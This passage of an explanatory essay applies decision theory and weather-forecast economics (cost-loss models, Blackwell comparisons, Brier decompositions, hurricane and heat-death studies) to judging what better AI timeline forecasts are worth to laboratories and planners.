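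How people measure the quantity of information also matters. Several economic models count independent observations, such as repeated tests of a product, and in those models even the first small amount of sampling has a positive marginal value. Chade and Schlee explain that a few observations quickly separate the possible states. But they construct a case where the value keeps growing at an increasing rate with the number of observations, so counting observations doesn't guarantee diminishing returns.

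Chade and Schlee show that the result doesn't depend on how information is measured. If the first unit of information costs something and has no marginal value, redefining the units won't make a small purchase worthwhile, because the costs have to be converted too. For AI timelines, the practical issue is what the first dollars spent on better forecasts would buy. Chade and Schlee conclude that zero marginal value at the start depends on severe restrictions on the kinds of information available, but that increasing returns over some range are hard to rule out.

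*A Tight Sufficient Condition for Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (De Lara and Gilotte, 2007) later gave a condition that depends only on the source of information. When it holds, the first small amount of information has no marginal value for any decision maker, whatever their preferences.

Whitmeyer asks what happens if someone chooses the information to suit the decision. He measures the quantity of information by how far it is expected to move the decision maker's beliefs. If someone picks the most useful information of each quantity, the first small amount always has a positive marginal value, and marginal value never increases as the quantity grows. If they pick the least useful information instead, the first small amount is almost always worthless.

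The laboratory's decision shows how large the difference can be. Each forecast below would improve the expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.20. This expected improvement is one measure of the kind Whitmeyer uses.

| Possible forecasts | Value to the laboratory |
|---|---|
| 0.2 or 0.4, equally likely | $0 |
| The truth (1 chance in 21), otherwise still 0.3 | About $0.7 million |
| 0.1 (1 chance in 5), otherwise 0.35 | $2 million |

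Anyone who wants to help this laboratory should therefore look for research with a reasonable chance of lowering the probability to well below 0.2, even if it will most likely raise the probability slightly. Research that is sure to move the probability by a modest amount would get the same score but help less.

### When one source is better for everyone

Those values are for one laboratory. Another laboratory whose safeguard cost $37 million would rank the forecasts differently. It wouldn't prepare at 0.3 or 0.35, so the last forecast in the table would be worthless to it. The forecast that might come out at 0.4 would be worth $1.5 million, because the laboratory would prepare at 0.4.

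Blackwell's theorem, which goes back to *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell 1951), shows when such disagreements can't happen. One source of information is at least as valuable as another to every decision maker, whatever the decision and the starting probabilities, exactly when someone who saw only the better source could imitate the worse one by adding random noise. For example, a newspaper that rounds a forecaster's probabilities to "likely" and "unlikely" is no more valuable to anyone than the forecaster, because anyone with the original numbers could do the rounding themselves.

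For events that either happen or don't, Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, showed that the comparison depends only on the rates of the two kinds of error. Take forecasters with a hit rate of 0.8 and a false alarm rate of 0.2, as in the cost-loss example, and a rival with a hit rate of 0.5 and a false alarm rate of 0.15. No user would do better with the rival, despite her lower false alarm rate, because treating a random quarter of the original "yes" forecasts as "no" would give the same false alarm rate of 0.15 and a higher hit rate of 0.6.

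The original forecasters can't match a rival with a hit rate of 0.6 and a false alarm rate of 0.1, because cutting their false alarm rate to 0.1 in the same way would reduce their hit rate to 0.4. The rival can't match them either, so some users should prefer the original forecasters and others the rival, depending on their cost-loss ratios.

AI timelines are even harder to rank, because each one is a distribution over dates. One forecaster might be better at telling whether a milestone will arrive within two years, and another at telling whether it will take more than twenty. A scoring rule will always rank one of them first, but that ranking is valid for every user only if Blackwell's condition holds. The theorem also assumes that users interpret the forecasts correctly. Apart from the price, a user who does so can't lose by getting the better source, though she may gain nothing. But someone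 who follows forecasts blindly can end up worse off, like the user with the $2 precaution in the cost-loss example.

### Deciding now or waiting for a better forecast

If the managers don't have to decide today and expect a better forecast next year, they could wait for it. They can't use the threshold of 0.2 to decide whether to wait, because it only compares acting with never acting.

*Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* (Jewson, Scher and Messori, 2020) extends the cost-loss model to this choice. In its example, an organizer has planned an event for Saturday. She can cancel on Thursday at cost C₂, or wait for Friday's more accurate forecast and cancel then at a higher cost, C₁. If she goes ahead and the weather is bad, she loses L, which is larger than either cost.

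On Friday she has an ordinary cost-loss decision, and she should cancel if the probability of bad weather is above C₁/L. On Thursday she has to work backwards from that decision, and she needs two numbers:

- q, the probability that Friday's forecast will be above the threshold, so that she cancels then;
- b, the probability that the weather will be bad if Friday's forecast is below the threshold and she goes ahead.

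Waiting will then cost her, on average,

q × C₁ + (1 − q) × b × L,

and she should cancel on Thursday only if C₂ is lower than that.

Suppose the laboratory's managers expect next year's forecast to be 0.1 or 0.5, with equal chances, and the safeguard will still cost $20 million. Then q is 0.5 and b is 0.1, so the expected cost of waiting is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 100, or $15 million. Acting now costs $20 million, so the forecast is worth $5 million. But delay usually adds to the expected loss. The managers should still wait if it adds $4 million, which brings the expected cost of waiting to $19 million, but they should prepare the safeguard now if it adds $6 million, which brings that cost to $21 million.

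A rise in the safeguard's price could have this effect. The managers see only a 50% chance that they will buy it next year, so a price of $28 million would add $4 million to their expected cost, and $32 million would add $6 million. The milestone might also arrive during the year they wait, while the laboratory is unprotected.

If the managers instead expect next year's forecast to be 0.25 or 0.35, today's probability is still 0.3, but waiting gains them nothing, and they should act now if the delay costs anything. This is why Jewson and colleagues say that the organizer needs "probabilities of probabilities". To decide on Thursday whether to wait, she needs to know both the chance of rain and how far that chance is likely to move by Friday.

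Applying the ordinary threshold on both days makes people act too early. The managers would prepare the safeguard today because 0.3 is above 0.2, even if waiting were free and the next forecast were worth $5 million. In this model, the rule never makes people wait too long. When the probability is below today's threshold, waiting is always at least as good as acting, because someone who waits can still decide never to act.

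Weather forecasters can estimate q and b from their past errors. If the forecasts are well calibrated and the errors follow a normal distribution, the variance of the change from one forecast to the next equals the drop in the variance of the error, so a forecast that won't become much more accurate won't change much. Jewson and colleagues used summer temperature forecasts for Stockholm, where the typical error was 4.21 degrees at 108 hours ahead and 3.79 degrees at 36 hours ahead. This implies that the forecast would typically change by about 1.8 degrees in between.

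Jewson and colleagues tested their rule on 2,760 summer days from 1989 to 2018, treating the hottest 30 percent of days as bad weather. They compared it with always deciding early, always waiting, and applying the ordinary threshold twice. In simulated data that fitted their assumptions, no other rule beat theirs. On the real forecasts, their rule did best overall, but applying the threshold twice did slightly better at some costs, which they attributed mostly to the smaller sample. In the simulations, their rule's advantage was largest when canceling late was cheap compared with the loss. When canceling late was expensive, waiting had little value and the simpler rules did nearly as well.

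Nobody has error statistics like these for AI timelines. People can see how much the forecasts have moved, but that is a good guide to the value of waiting only if forecasters respond correctly to new evidence. If they overreact, next year's forecast may move a long way without being much more accurate. Forecasters can also underestimate how far their forecasts will move, as the AI Futures Project did before its November revision. A laboratory that used the group's August forecasts to decide whether to wait would probably have undervalued the next update.

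A decision maker can sometimes pay to make waiting cheaper. Jewson and colleagues mention a local government that could build a flood defense now and improve it later if projections of sea level rise get worse, though this would probably cost more than building it to the higher standard at the start. Suppose the laboratory could avoid the $6 million cost of delay by spending $2 million on design work today. Waiting would then cost $17 million in total, compared with $20 million for preparing the whole safeguard now and $21 million for waiting without the design work. The managers should therefore pay for the design work and wait.

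### Scoring AI questions by how informative they are

Forecasters have used a related idea to choose which questions about AI to ask. For *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, generalists with strong forecasting records. The interviewees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named earlier events that were at least 10 percent likely and would change their estimate a lot. The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions.

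Studying all 75 questions in depth would have taken too long, so McCaslin and colleagues filtered them using quick judgments and gave a selection to eight superforecasters and eleven experts. The superforecasters were skeptical of AI risk, with an average extinction estimate of 0.25 percent, while the experts averaged 17 percent. For each question, participants estimated the probability that the event would happen and the risk of extinction if it did.

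The score measures how much a participant expects to learn from the answer to a question. It is the average distance between her current estimate of extinction risk and her estimate after each possible answer, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is, divided by what she would learn from knowing for certain whether AI will cause extinction. The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A score of 100 percent means the answer would remove all her uncertainty. An event that would completely change her mind still scores low if she thinks it will almost certainly not happen.

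| Event | Superforecasters' average score | Experts' average score |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response doesn't reduce the risk | 6.34% | Not asked |
| By 2030, AI systems keep many people from their money, voting, moving freely or other basic activities | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years before 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
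| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI system that has sought power | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| By 2070, no AI system is both highly capable and apparently aligned with human aims | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| AI reaches parity with human intelligence before 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |

McCaslin and colleagues also had the superforecasters score ten of the most popular AI questions on the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the thirteen interview questions in the comparison scored higher than all ten. Among questions about events up to 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). Among questions about later dates, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not significant. The size of the gap suggests that popularity is a poor guide to which AI questions are worth forecasting, although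 a deliberate search for informative questions could be expected to do better than platforms that weren't trying to find them.

The last row of the table, which comes from one of the platforms, is the closest to an AI timeline. The superforecasters thought human-level AI by 2040 was about as likely as not, but on average, learning that it would happen would not have changed their estimate of extinction risk. The experts' estimate would have risen by a factor of 1.4. A better timeline would therefore help the experts estimate extinction risk but would hardly help the superforecasters do so. It might still help both groups decide when to act, since a date can change the best time to take a precaution without changing estimates of the overall risk.

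The individual scores are fragile. Only four of the experts answered the question about human-level AI. One superforecaster accounted for most of the 3.55 percent score in the table, because she gave the event a 0.5 percent chance but said it would raise her estimate of extinction risk a hundredfold. After correcting for the number of comparisons, McCaslin and colleagues found no significant differences between individual questions in either group. The filtering was unreliable too. One question they had picked at random from the lower half of the list, about AI systems buying goods by themselves, came second among the experts' questions for 2030.

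This score also differs from the value of information to a decision maker, because it measures changes in belief and leaves out what anyone would do about them. The laboratory's forecast of 0.25 or 0.35 would score about 1 percent, which would have ranked it around sixth among the 23 questions that the superforecasters scored, even though it is worth nothing to the laboratory. The forecast of 0.1 or 0.5 would score 17 percent, but it provides 36 percent of the value of perfect information.

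The study's numbers come closer to measuring decision value when combined with an action threshold, the level of risk at which a decision maker would change course. In a follow-up survey, the superforecasters considered combinations of four alarming events, including AI killing over a million people and experts concluding that extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible and cheap. They gave a 2.8 percent chance that both of these would happen. If both did, their average estimate of extinction risk would rise from 0.94 percent to 6.2 percent. A government that shared their views and had a threshold of 5 percent would then change course. With a threshold of 20 percent, it wouldn't change course even if all four events happened, because the estimate would rise only to about 10 percent.

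The starting estimate of 0.94 percent was much higher than the 0.25 percent in the main survey, after two of the superforecasters roughly quadrupled their estimates between the surveys. People whose views move that much may be wrong about how they would react to future events. McCaslin and colleagues suggest comparing the forecasters' predicted changes of mind with their actual ones from 2030, when the earliest questions resolve.

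## Calibration, resolution and precision: which kind of accuracy pays

The forecast of 0.1 or 0.5 was worth $5 million to the laboratory, assuming the milestone arrives 10 percent of the time after a forecast of 0.1 and 50 percent of the time after a forecast of 0.5. A forecaster whose probabilities match frequencies like this is well calibrated. But she could have been just as well calibrated by answering 0.3 every time, and the managers would have learned nothing. They also needed her to separate the cases where the milestone arrives from those where it doesn't, an ability meteorologists call resolution.

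Allan Murphy showed in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973) how the Brier score combines these two qualities with the uncertainty of the event itself. Take each probability p that a forecaster uses. Let w be the share of occasions on which she uses it, o the share of those occasions on which the event happens, and s the base rate. Adding up over all the probabilities she uses,

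Brier score = Σ w(p − o)² − Σ w(o − s)² + s(1 − s).

The first sum is her calibration error, which is zero if each probability she gives matches how often those events happen. The second is her resolution, which lowers the score and so improves it. The last term, the uncertainty, is the same for everyone who answers the same questions. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* explains that this is the score of someone who always gives the base rate. A Brier score of 0.09 is excellent on questions where the answer is "yes" half the time, because the base rate alone would score 0.25. If the answer is "yes" only 10 percent of the time, anyone can score 0.09 by answering 10 percent to everything.

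### Which errors users can correct

Suppose four forecasters advise laboratories like the one in the example, where the base rate is 0.3 and the action threshold is 0.2. Three of them have the same information, which lets them sort cases into two equally common groups. The milestone arrives 10 percent of the time in one group and 50 percent of the time in the other, but the three forecasters assign different probabilities to the groups.

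| Forecaster | Probabilities given | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | Value if managers trust the numbers | Value after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | $0 | $0 |
| Calibrated | 0.1 or 0.5 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 | $5 million | $5 million |
| Exaggerating | 0 or 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.22 | $5 million | $5 million |
| Timid | 0.25 or 0.35 | 0.0225 | 0.04 | 0.1925 | $0 | $5 million |

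The exaggerating forecaster has the worst score of the four, but her forecasts are worth as much as the calibrated forecaster's because her errors don't move either probability across the threshold. The timid forecaster has a better score, but her forecasts are worth nothing to managers who trust her numbers, since they would prepare the safeguard at both 0.25 and 0.35. Once they learn that the milestone arrives only 10 percent of the time when she gives 0.25, they can skip the safeguard in those cases and save the full $5 million.

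Richardson describes this kind of relabeling as a general remedy for miscalibrated weather forecasts. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert say that statistical correction can always fix calibration in principle, but can't improve resolution. If managers replaced the first forecaster's 0.3 with another number, they would still have the same number for every case. *Budget Cutting and the Value of Weather Services* (Doswell and Brooks, 1998) gives an extreme example of a correctable error. A weather service that is always wrong would be quite valuable to an intelligent user, who would prepare for the opposite of every forecast.

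*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* sets out a simple way to use this correction to measure calibration error and resolution. Correcting the exaggerating forecaster's numbers improves her score from 0.22 to 0.17, and that 0.05 improvement is her calibration error. Her corrected score is 0.04 better than the score for the base rate, and that 0.04 is her resolution.

A forecaster without resolution is worthless only to people who already know the base rate. Doswell and Brooks point out that a farmer deciding whether to buy hail insurance needs to know how often hail falls. Hailstorm warnings, which usually come less than an hour ahead, hardly matter for that decision. AI laboratories have no agreed base rate for their milestones, so even a forecaster who gave every laboratory the same probability could help one whose own starting estimate was badly wrong.

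Calibration errors can be expensive until someone corrects them. If a forecaster always gave 0.15 when the right number was 0.3, managers who trusted her would skip the safeguard and lose $30 million on average, $10 million more than if they had ignored her. Weather forecasters can find such an error in their records. Sarma and colleagues point out that AGI forecasters have no comparable record, and that good calibration on short, well-specified questions may not carry over to long, vague ones. Managers who suspect a timeline is too early or too late therefore have to guess how much to correct it. Good initial calibration is thus more valuable for AI timelines than for weather forecasts.

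### A better score that is worth less

A forecast can score better than another and still be worth less, even when both are perfectly calibrated. Forecast Y gives the laboratory a probability of 0.25 nine times in ten and 0.75 the rest of the time. Forecast Z gives 0.18 or 0.42, equally often, and both forecasts average 0.3.

| Forecast | Resolution | Brier score | Value if the safeguard costs $20 million | Value if it costs $50 million |
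|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y: 0.25 or 0.75 | 0.0225 | 0.1875 | $0 | $2.5 million |
| Z: 0.18 or 0.42 | 0.0144 | 0.1956 | $1 million | $0 |

With the $20 million safeguard, managers who use Y prepare every time, just as they would without Y. Managers who use Z skip the safeguard when the forecast is 0.18, which saves them an average of $2 million in those cases, or $1 million across all cases. Most of Y's resolution comes from its occasional forecasts of 0.75, but these don't change what the managers do, because they were already going to prepare.

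Z is the better forecast for laboratories with thresholds between 0.18 and about 0.34, and Y is better for those with thresholds between about 0.34 and 0.75. Y scores better because it helps over a wider range. A calibrated forecast's resolution is exactly twice its value per dollar of potential loss, averaged across thresholds from 0 to 1. A funder who wants to help laboratories with every possible threshold equally should pay for Y, while one who knows that most precautions against AI risks have thresholds near 0.2 should pay for Z.

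This disagreement can't arise when one forecast is better informed than the other in Blackwell's sense. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that being better informed in a similar sense improves the resolution term for every score that rewards forecasters for reporting their true beliefs. A forecast with higher resolution isn't always better informed in this sense, though. Y has the higher resolution, but nobody could produce Z by adding noise to Y.

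In 1987, according to Doswell and Brooks's summary, Murphy and Martin Ehrendorfer argued that no single measure captures every aspect of accuracy, even for yes/no forecasts, so no single measure suits every user, and value can fall while measured accuracy rises. The forecasters in the cost-loss example caught 16 of 20 events and raised 16 false alarms. If they predicted the event more often, and caught 18 events with 40 false alarms, their hit rate would rise from 0.8 to 0.9. But for a user who pays $20 for each precaution and loses $100 to each unprotected event, total costs over the 100 occasions would rise from $1,040 to $1,360, and the relative value of the forecasts would fall from 0.6 to 0.4.

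Similar gaps appear outside meteorology. Batchelor (2011), in *Accuracy versus Profitability*, gives examples of financial forecasters whose accuracy did not match their profitability, and distinguishes frequent small movements from large ones. Kolassa (2023), in *Using Simulation to Determine When Forecast Accuracy Matters*, advises companies to simulate the decision a forecast informs before they spend millions to make it more accurate.

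None of this makes accuracy a bad thing to pay for in general. Doswell and Brooks think it unlikely that most users would gain if weather forecasts became less accurate by any reasonable measure. The reversals matter most to a buyer choosing between two specific improvements with one decision in mind.

### What finer forecasts have bought

Meteorologists can make their probabilities finer by computing the weather on a more detailed grid or by running the model more times. Richardson reports that when ECMWF refined the grid of its ensemble model, forecasts of unusual temperatures improved for all the users in a comparison over 57 winter cases. The users' cost-loss ratios ranged from 0.02 to 0.25, and those with the lowest ratios gained substantially more than the rest.

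Using more than about 50 runs also mainly helps users with low cost-loss ratios, which a center would miss if it looked only at the Brier skill score. In Richardson's idealized comparison, the underlying forecasts of a common event and a rarer one had the same Brier skill score, one-seventh, but extra runs offered much benefit only for the rarer event.

Weather forecasters have to divide limited computing power between making a model more detailed and running it more times. In the 2014 comparison by Palmer and Richardson, ECMWF's ensemble was worth more than its single high-resolution forecast at every cost-loss ratio. Users benefited more from a good estimate of the uncertainty than from one very detailed prediction. A detailed month-by-month account of AI development could have the same weakness if it doesn't give probabilities for the alternatives.

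People who forecast by judgment can't simply add runs, and many foreign policy analysts doubt that their probabilities should be precise at all. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) opens with a vague estimate from 1961. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that the Bay of Pigs invasion would succeed at about 30 percent, but they told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean that the odds were good.

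Friedman and colleagues measured the value of precision using 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 questions in a US government forecasting tournament between 2011 and 2015. The questions covered events such as elections, economic growth and nuclear tests. They sorted the probabilities into equal bins, replaced each one with the midpoint of its bin, and recalculated the Brier scores. Seven bins correspond to a scale of phrases such as "very unlikely" that US intelligence agencies have used. Three bins correspond to low, moderate and high confidence, and two correspond to phrases such as "we assess", which convey only that something is probably true.

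| Forecasters | Median worsening with seven bins | With three bins | With two bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained groups | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

Rounding hurt the best forecasters most. Their percentage losses are large partly because their scores were already so good, with a median of 0.032 compared with 0.121 for all forecasters. Most of the damage came from rounding extreme probabilities. Rounding superforecasters' probabilities below 15 percent into a single bin worsened their scores by a median of 32 percent, while rounding those near even odds worsened them by only 1 percent. For forecasters as a whole, rounding the extreme probabilities slightly improved the median score. People who would act at very low probabilities need fine distinctions most, and they can therefore get them only from good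 forecasters.

Friedman and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of bins at which rounding forecasts no longer made them detectably less accurate. The average was 6.1 per question, and 11.3 for the average superforecaster. An hour of training in probability raised a person's count by about two-thirds of a bin, while education and numeracy made no detectable difference. The lowest of eleven equal bins runs from 0 to 9 percent, so the bin count alone doesn't show that superforecasters can tell a 2 percent chance from an 8 percent chance.

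The study also provides little evidence about long timelines. People made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the questions closed, and Friedman and colleagues caution that their data can't show whether precision helps over several years. They also measured accuracy rather than value, and rounding can affect the two very differently. If someone rounded forecast Z into seven bins, 0.18 would become 0.21 and 0.42 would become 0.36. The Brier score would worsen by only 1.3 percent, but both numbers would be above the laboratory's threshold, so the forecast would lose its entire $1 million value. The same rounding would turn 0.1 into 0.07 and leave 0.5 unchanged, so the $5 million forecast would keep its full value. Precision matters near the threshold, and a laboratory that knows its threshold can ask forecasters to be especially careful there.

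### How fine a date has to be

The lead time of an action sets the threshold for a date forecast. A law that takes two years to have any effect can help only if the milestone is more than two years away, so ministers considering it need to know the chance of that, and may not need to know anything more about the date.

Sarma and colleagues, writing for RAND in early 2026, called the difference between AGI in 2027 and in 2030 "a distinction of limited operational consequence". They thought it mattered more that informed forecasts had moved AGI so much closer over the previous five years. Their advice assumes long lead times. Research programs take years to mature, for example, and legislators and officials need years to strengthen unemployment insurance. Planners therefore have to start now whether they expect AGI in 2027 or 2030. They also favor investments that would be useful whenever AGI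 arrives, such as expertise in testing AI systems.

Jurkovic drew nearly the opposite conclusion in November. Jurkovic, whose median forecast for superintelligence was perhaps early 2028, argued that in many of the futures where the leading company hasn't made its AI safe in time, only a pause or an aggressive slowdown within 6 to 12 months could avert a catastrophe. Jurkovic thought most people in AI safety outside technical research were working on plans that wouldn't produce results that soon, and that they should instead press the laboratories to slow down voluntarily, lobby California's government or, if a major AI incident happened, lobby in Washington. Jurkovic's suggestions for outside technical researchers included measuring how far AI has automated AI research, which would help make a pause workable.

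This argument assumes that some useful actions take less than a year, and that people can't pursue them without giving up slower work. Suppose a team can carry out only one of two plans. The fast plan takes six months and averts 10 percent of the loss from a dangerous milestone. The slow plan averts 40 percent, but it takes two years and achieves nothing if the milestone comes first. If the milestone is certain to be more than six months away, the slow plan is better when there is more than a 25 percent chance that the milestone is over two years away.

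The team should choose the fast plan if it knows the milestone will arrive at the end of 2027, and the slow plan if it knows the milestone will arrive at the end of 2030. But if the slow plan took nine months, it would be better for both dates, and if it took ten years, the fast plan would be better for both. The difference between 2027 and 2030 matters to this team only because the slow plan would be finished between those dates. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that many of the preparations they recommend wouldn't be ready in time on the shortest credible timelines.

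With the same numbers, the forecast only has to be precise enough to tell the team whether the milestone is more than two years away. If the team sees a 40 percent chance that it is, it should choose the slow plan, which averts 16 percent of the loss on average. Knowing for certain whether the milestone is more than two years away would raise that average to 22 percent, and also knowing the exact month would not raise it further.

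The team can't make this choice from a median alone, even one that moves a long way. In a February 2026 note on an earlier post, *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic put the median for AGI at the end of 2029. By November 17 it was back to about the end of 2027, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic, according to a later note on the same post. The chance that AGI was more than two years away was therefore above 50 percent in February and below 50 percent in November. With a long enough tail, though, the November chance could still have been above 25 percent, in which case the team should have kept to the slow plan. A forecaster who published the chance of each milestone arriving within one, two and five years would help such teams more than one who kept refining a median.

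Some plans need more time than either a 2027 or a 2030 forecast of superintelligence allows. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), a response to an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that making the risk from superintelligence very small would take many years of slowdown. It recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible while trying to negotiate an international agreement. If that is right, moving the forecast from 2027 to 2030 hardly changes the advice. Lifland reads Amodei as believing that a slowdown within the United States would probably be enough. Research into how long the safety work will take would do more to settle that disagreement than a more precise forecast of when superintelligence will arrive.

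### Milestones that nobody can settle

All of these calculations treat the milestone as something that clearly either happens or doesn't. Toby Ord accepts that there may be no clear moment when his own milestone, AI that could take over the world, arrives. He compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers can't say exactly when they enter the cloud, but they can see from the ground that it's ahead and sensibly bring ropes, because they won't be able to see far inside it. Ord adds that such concepts become less useful as people get close to them, and that AGI is already at that stage.

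A reader of Ord's essay objected that people would argue for years about whether AI "could take over", just as they already argue about whether AGI has arrived, and that forecasters should choose milestones they can measure. Ord replied that a forecast of a measurable milestone, such as when AI could replace people in 99 percent of remote jobs, would need a second forecast of how that date relates to the danger. He added that forecasters would spend their effort on the last 1 percent of those jobs, some of which people might keep for legal or personal reasons unrelated to the danger.

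What a laboratory should do can easily depend on the second forecast. Suppose forecasters give a 25 percent chance that AI will reach the remote-work milestone within three years. If dangerous AI would exist in 60 percent of the cases where that happens and in 4 percent of the cases where it doesn't, the chance of dangerous AI is 18 percent, and the laboratory with the threshold of 20 percent shouldn't prepare its safeguard. If the 60 percent is really 80 percent, the chance is 23 percent and the laboratory should prepare it. The managers couldn't learn whether 60 or 80 percent is right from any improvement in the precise forecast.

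A vague milestone is harmless to a decision maker if every reasonable reading of it leads to the same action. If a forecaster would give 0.4 for the loosest reading of "AGI" and 0.25 for the strictest, the laboratory should prepare without waiting for a definition. If she would give only 0.1 for the strictest, the two readings lead to different actions, and the managers need to work out which one matches the loss they fear.

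Sarma and colleagues discuss a deeper version of the objection, that AI abilities are too uneven for AGI to be a single threshold. A system that beats people in 80 percent of fields might be close to AGI or very far from it, depending on the other 20 percent. They answer that the definition still makes sense if it requires human-level performance in every field, but that the unevenness makes progress toward it hard to interpret.

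Careful definitions help only partly. Kokotajlo and colleagues define the Automated Coder by whether a company would rather give up its human software engineers or its AI. This is much clearer than "AGI", and it matters for the pace of research. But companies are unlikely ever to face that choice, so somebody will have to judge what they would have done.

The lasting problem with vague milestones is that nobody can score the forecasts. If people can't agree on whether the milestone arrived, users can't learn that a forecaster's 25 percent should have been 10 percent, so they can't make the correction that raised the value of the timid forecaster's numbers from nothing to $5 million. Forecasters can partly solve this by also answering narrower questions that will settle sooner. Sarma and colleagues suggest observable signs for reconsidering plans, such as AI systems completing software projects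 of several weeks on their own. A forecaster's record on questions like these would show whether she tends to expect progress too early or too late. Users would still have to judge how much the same bias affects her forecast of the vaguer milestone they care about.

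## What better weather forecasts have been measured to be worth

It is clear afterwards whether a hurricane arrived and how hard the wind blew, and governments keep records of what forecasters predicted, what storms destroyed and how many people died each day. Economists have used these records to estimate what better forecasts are worth to real people, who may be less careful than the ideal users of the cost-loss model. They have also tested one long-range forecast in a field experiment.

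### Hurricanes

Molina and Rudik (2024), in *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts*, studied all 31 hurricanes that reached the continental United States between 2005 and 2022. For a February 2026 revision, they rebuilt the official forecasts for the three days before landfall, county by county, and compared them with the actual winds, damage and federal emergency spending.

Forecasts strongly affect federal spending on evacuations, temporary levees, generators and other precautions. Counties with forecast winds above 30 meters per second (67 mph), close to hurricane force, received about $36 million more than counties with forecast winds below 5 meters per second. For forecast winds of 20 to 25 meters per second, the difference was $4 million.

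Molina and Rudik compared hurricane damage in counties that had similar wind and rain but different forecasts. Where forecasters had underestimated the wind by 4 to 6 meters per second, damage was $47 million higher than where they had been about right. An underestimate of 8 to 10 meters per second, enough to put a hurricane one or two categories too low, added about $220 million in damage, or around 15 percent of the county's annual output, and $20 million in federal recovery spending. Since the wind and rain were similar, the extra damage presumably occurred because people took fewer precautions.

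Damage was slightly lower where forecasts had been too high. Molina and Rudik warn that this doesn't justify exaggerating forecasts, because they couldn't measure everything people spent on needless precautions, and repeated exaggeration might make the public trust forecasters less.

### Valuing precautions that nobody recorded

A better forecast would change both the damage from underestimates and the amount people spend on emergency supplies, boarding up windows and leaving town. Nobody records most of that spending. To account for it, Molina and Rudik assume that people choose the precautions that minimize their expected total cost, which is the cost of the precautions plus the damage.

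If a family has already chosen the best level of precaution, spending another $10 would reduce its expected damage by about $10, leaving its total cost about the same. Economists call this the envelope theorem. When forecasts become slightly more accurate, people change how much they spend on precautions, but the resulting change in expected damage roughly offsets the change in spending. The saving is therefore about equal to how much expected damage would fall if people kept responding to each forecast as they do now, which Molina and Rudik could estimate from damage records alone.

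Let σ be the standard deviation of the forecast error, in meters per second. Let β be the extra damage for each unit of squared error, when the actual wind is the same. The average squared error of an unbiased forecast is σ², so errors add βσ² to expected damage. For each meter per second by which σ falls, a small improvement saves

2σβ.

For counties with hurricane-force winds, Molina and Rudik estimated that β was about $5.5 million, counting both damage and recovery spending. At the average σ in their data, 1.4, this gives a value of about $15.5 million per unit reduction in σ, so reducing σ by 0.1 would be worth about $1.5 million per hurricane to each of these counties. Molina and Rudik found no detectable value in counties with weaker winds.

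In 2007 the US government started a program to improve hurricane forecasts. Errors in wind-speed forecasts fell by about 0.4 percent a year before the program and about 3 percent a year afterwards. Molina and Rudik estimate that, compared with the old trend, the faster improvement cut the total cost of hurricanes by 19 percent, or about $2 billion per hurricane. The program's research and operations cost about $250 million from 2009 to 2019, around an eighth of the estimated average saving from a single hurricane. But some of the faster progress might have happened anyway as satellites and computers improved.

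The estimate also depends on people responding well to forecasts. If families ignore forecasts or overreact to them, the costs and benefits of changing their precautions no longer cancel out, and the true value could be higher or lower. The formula is exact only for small improvements, but at the rates above, errors in 2022 were about a third smaller than the old trend implied. The estimate also leaves out storm surge forecasts and some long-run harms, such as later deaths. Including them would probably raise the value.

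### Deaths from heat and cold

In *Fatal Errors*, Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine (2023) studied whether ordinary temperature forecasts save lives. They matched deaths in the continental United States from April 2005 to July 2017 with each county's temperature and the National Weather Service's forecast from the day before. They controlled for the actual temperature, the season and the place to separate the effect of a bad forecast from that of bad weather.

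More accurate forecasts save lives only if the risk of death is convex in the forecast error, meaning that errors in one direction cause more deaths than equal errors in the other direction prevent. Suppose that on a hot day, a forecast 2 degrees too low leads to 10 extra deaths because people prepare too little. If a forecast 2 degrees too high prevented 10 deaths because people prepared more, correcting both errors would save nobody. If it prevented none, correcting both would save 10 lives.

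Whether the risk is convex depends on what people do with the forecast. Some precautions, which Shrader and colleagues call "appropriate", work best at the temperature people planned for, so errors in either direction can be harmful. Choosing clothes is an example. Other precautions, which they call "protective", may keep protecting people even when overdone, like staying in an air-conditioned room. Shrader and colleagues could not know in advance which kind was more common.

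Shrader and colleagues found that forecasts that were too mild increased deaths, while forecasts that were too extreme did not reduce them, so errors increased deaths on balance. They estimate that halving the standard deviation of the errors would save 2,200 lives a year, which is less than 0.1 percent of US deaths. In a 2022 draft they had estimated 1,700, so their revisions raised the figure by almost 30 percent. They also found that electricity use responds to forecasts, which makes it more plausible that people's reactions to forecasts explain the deaths.

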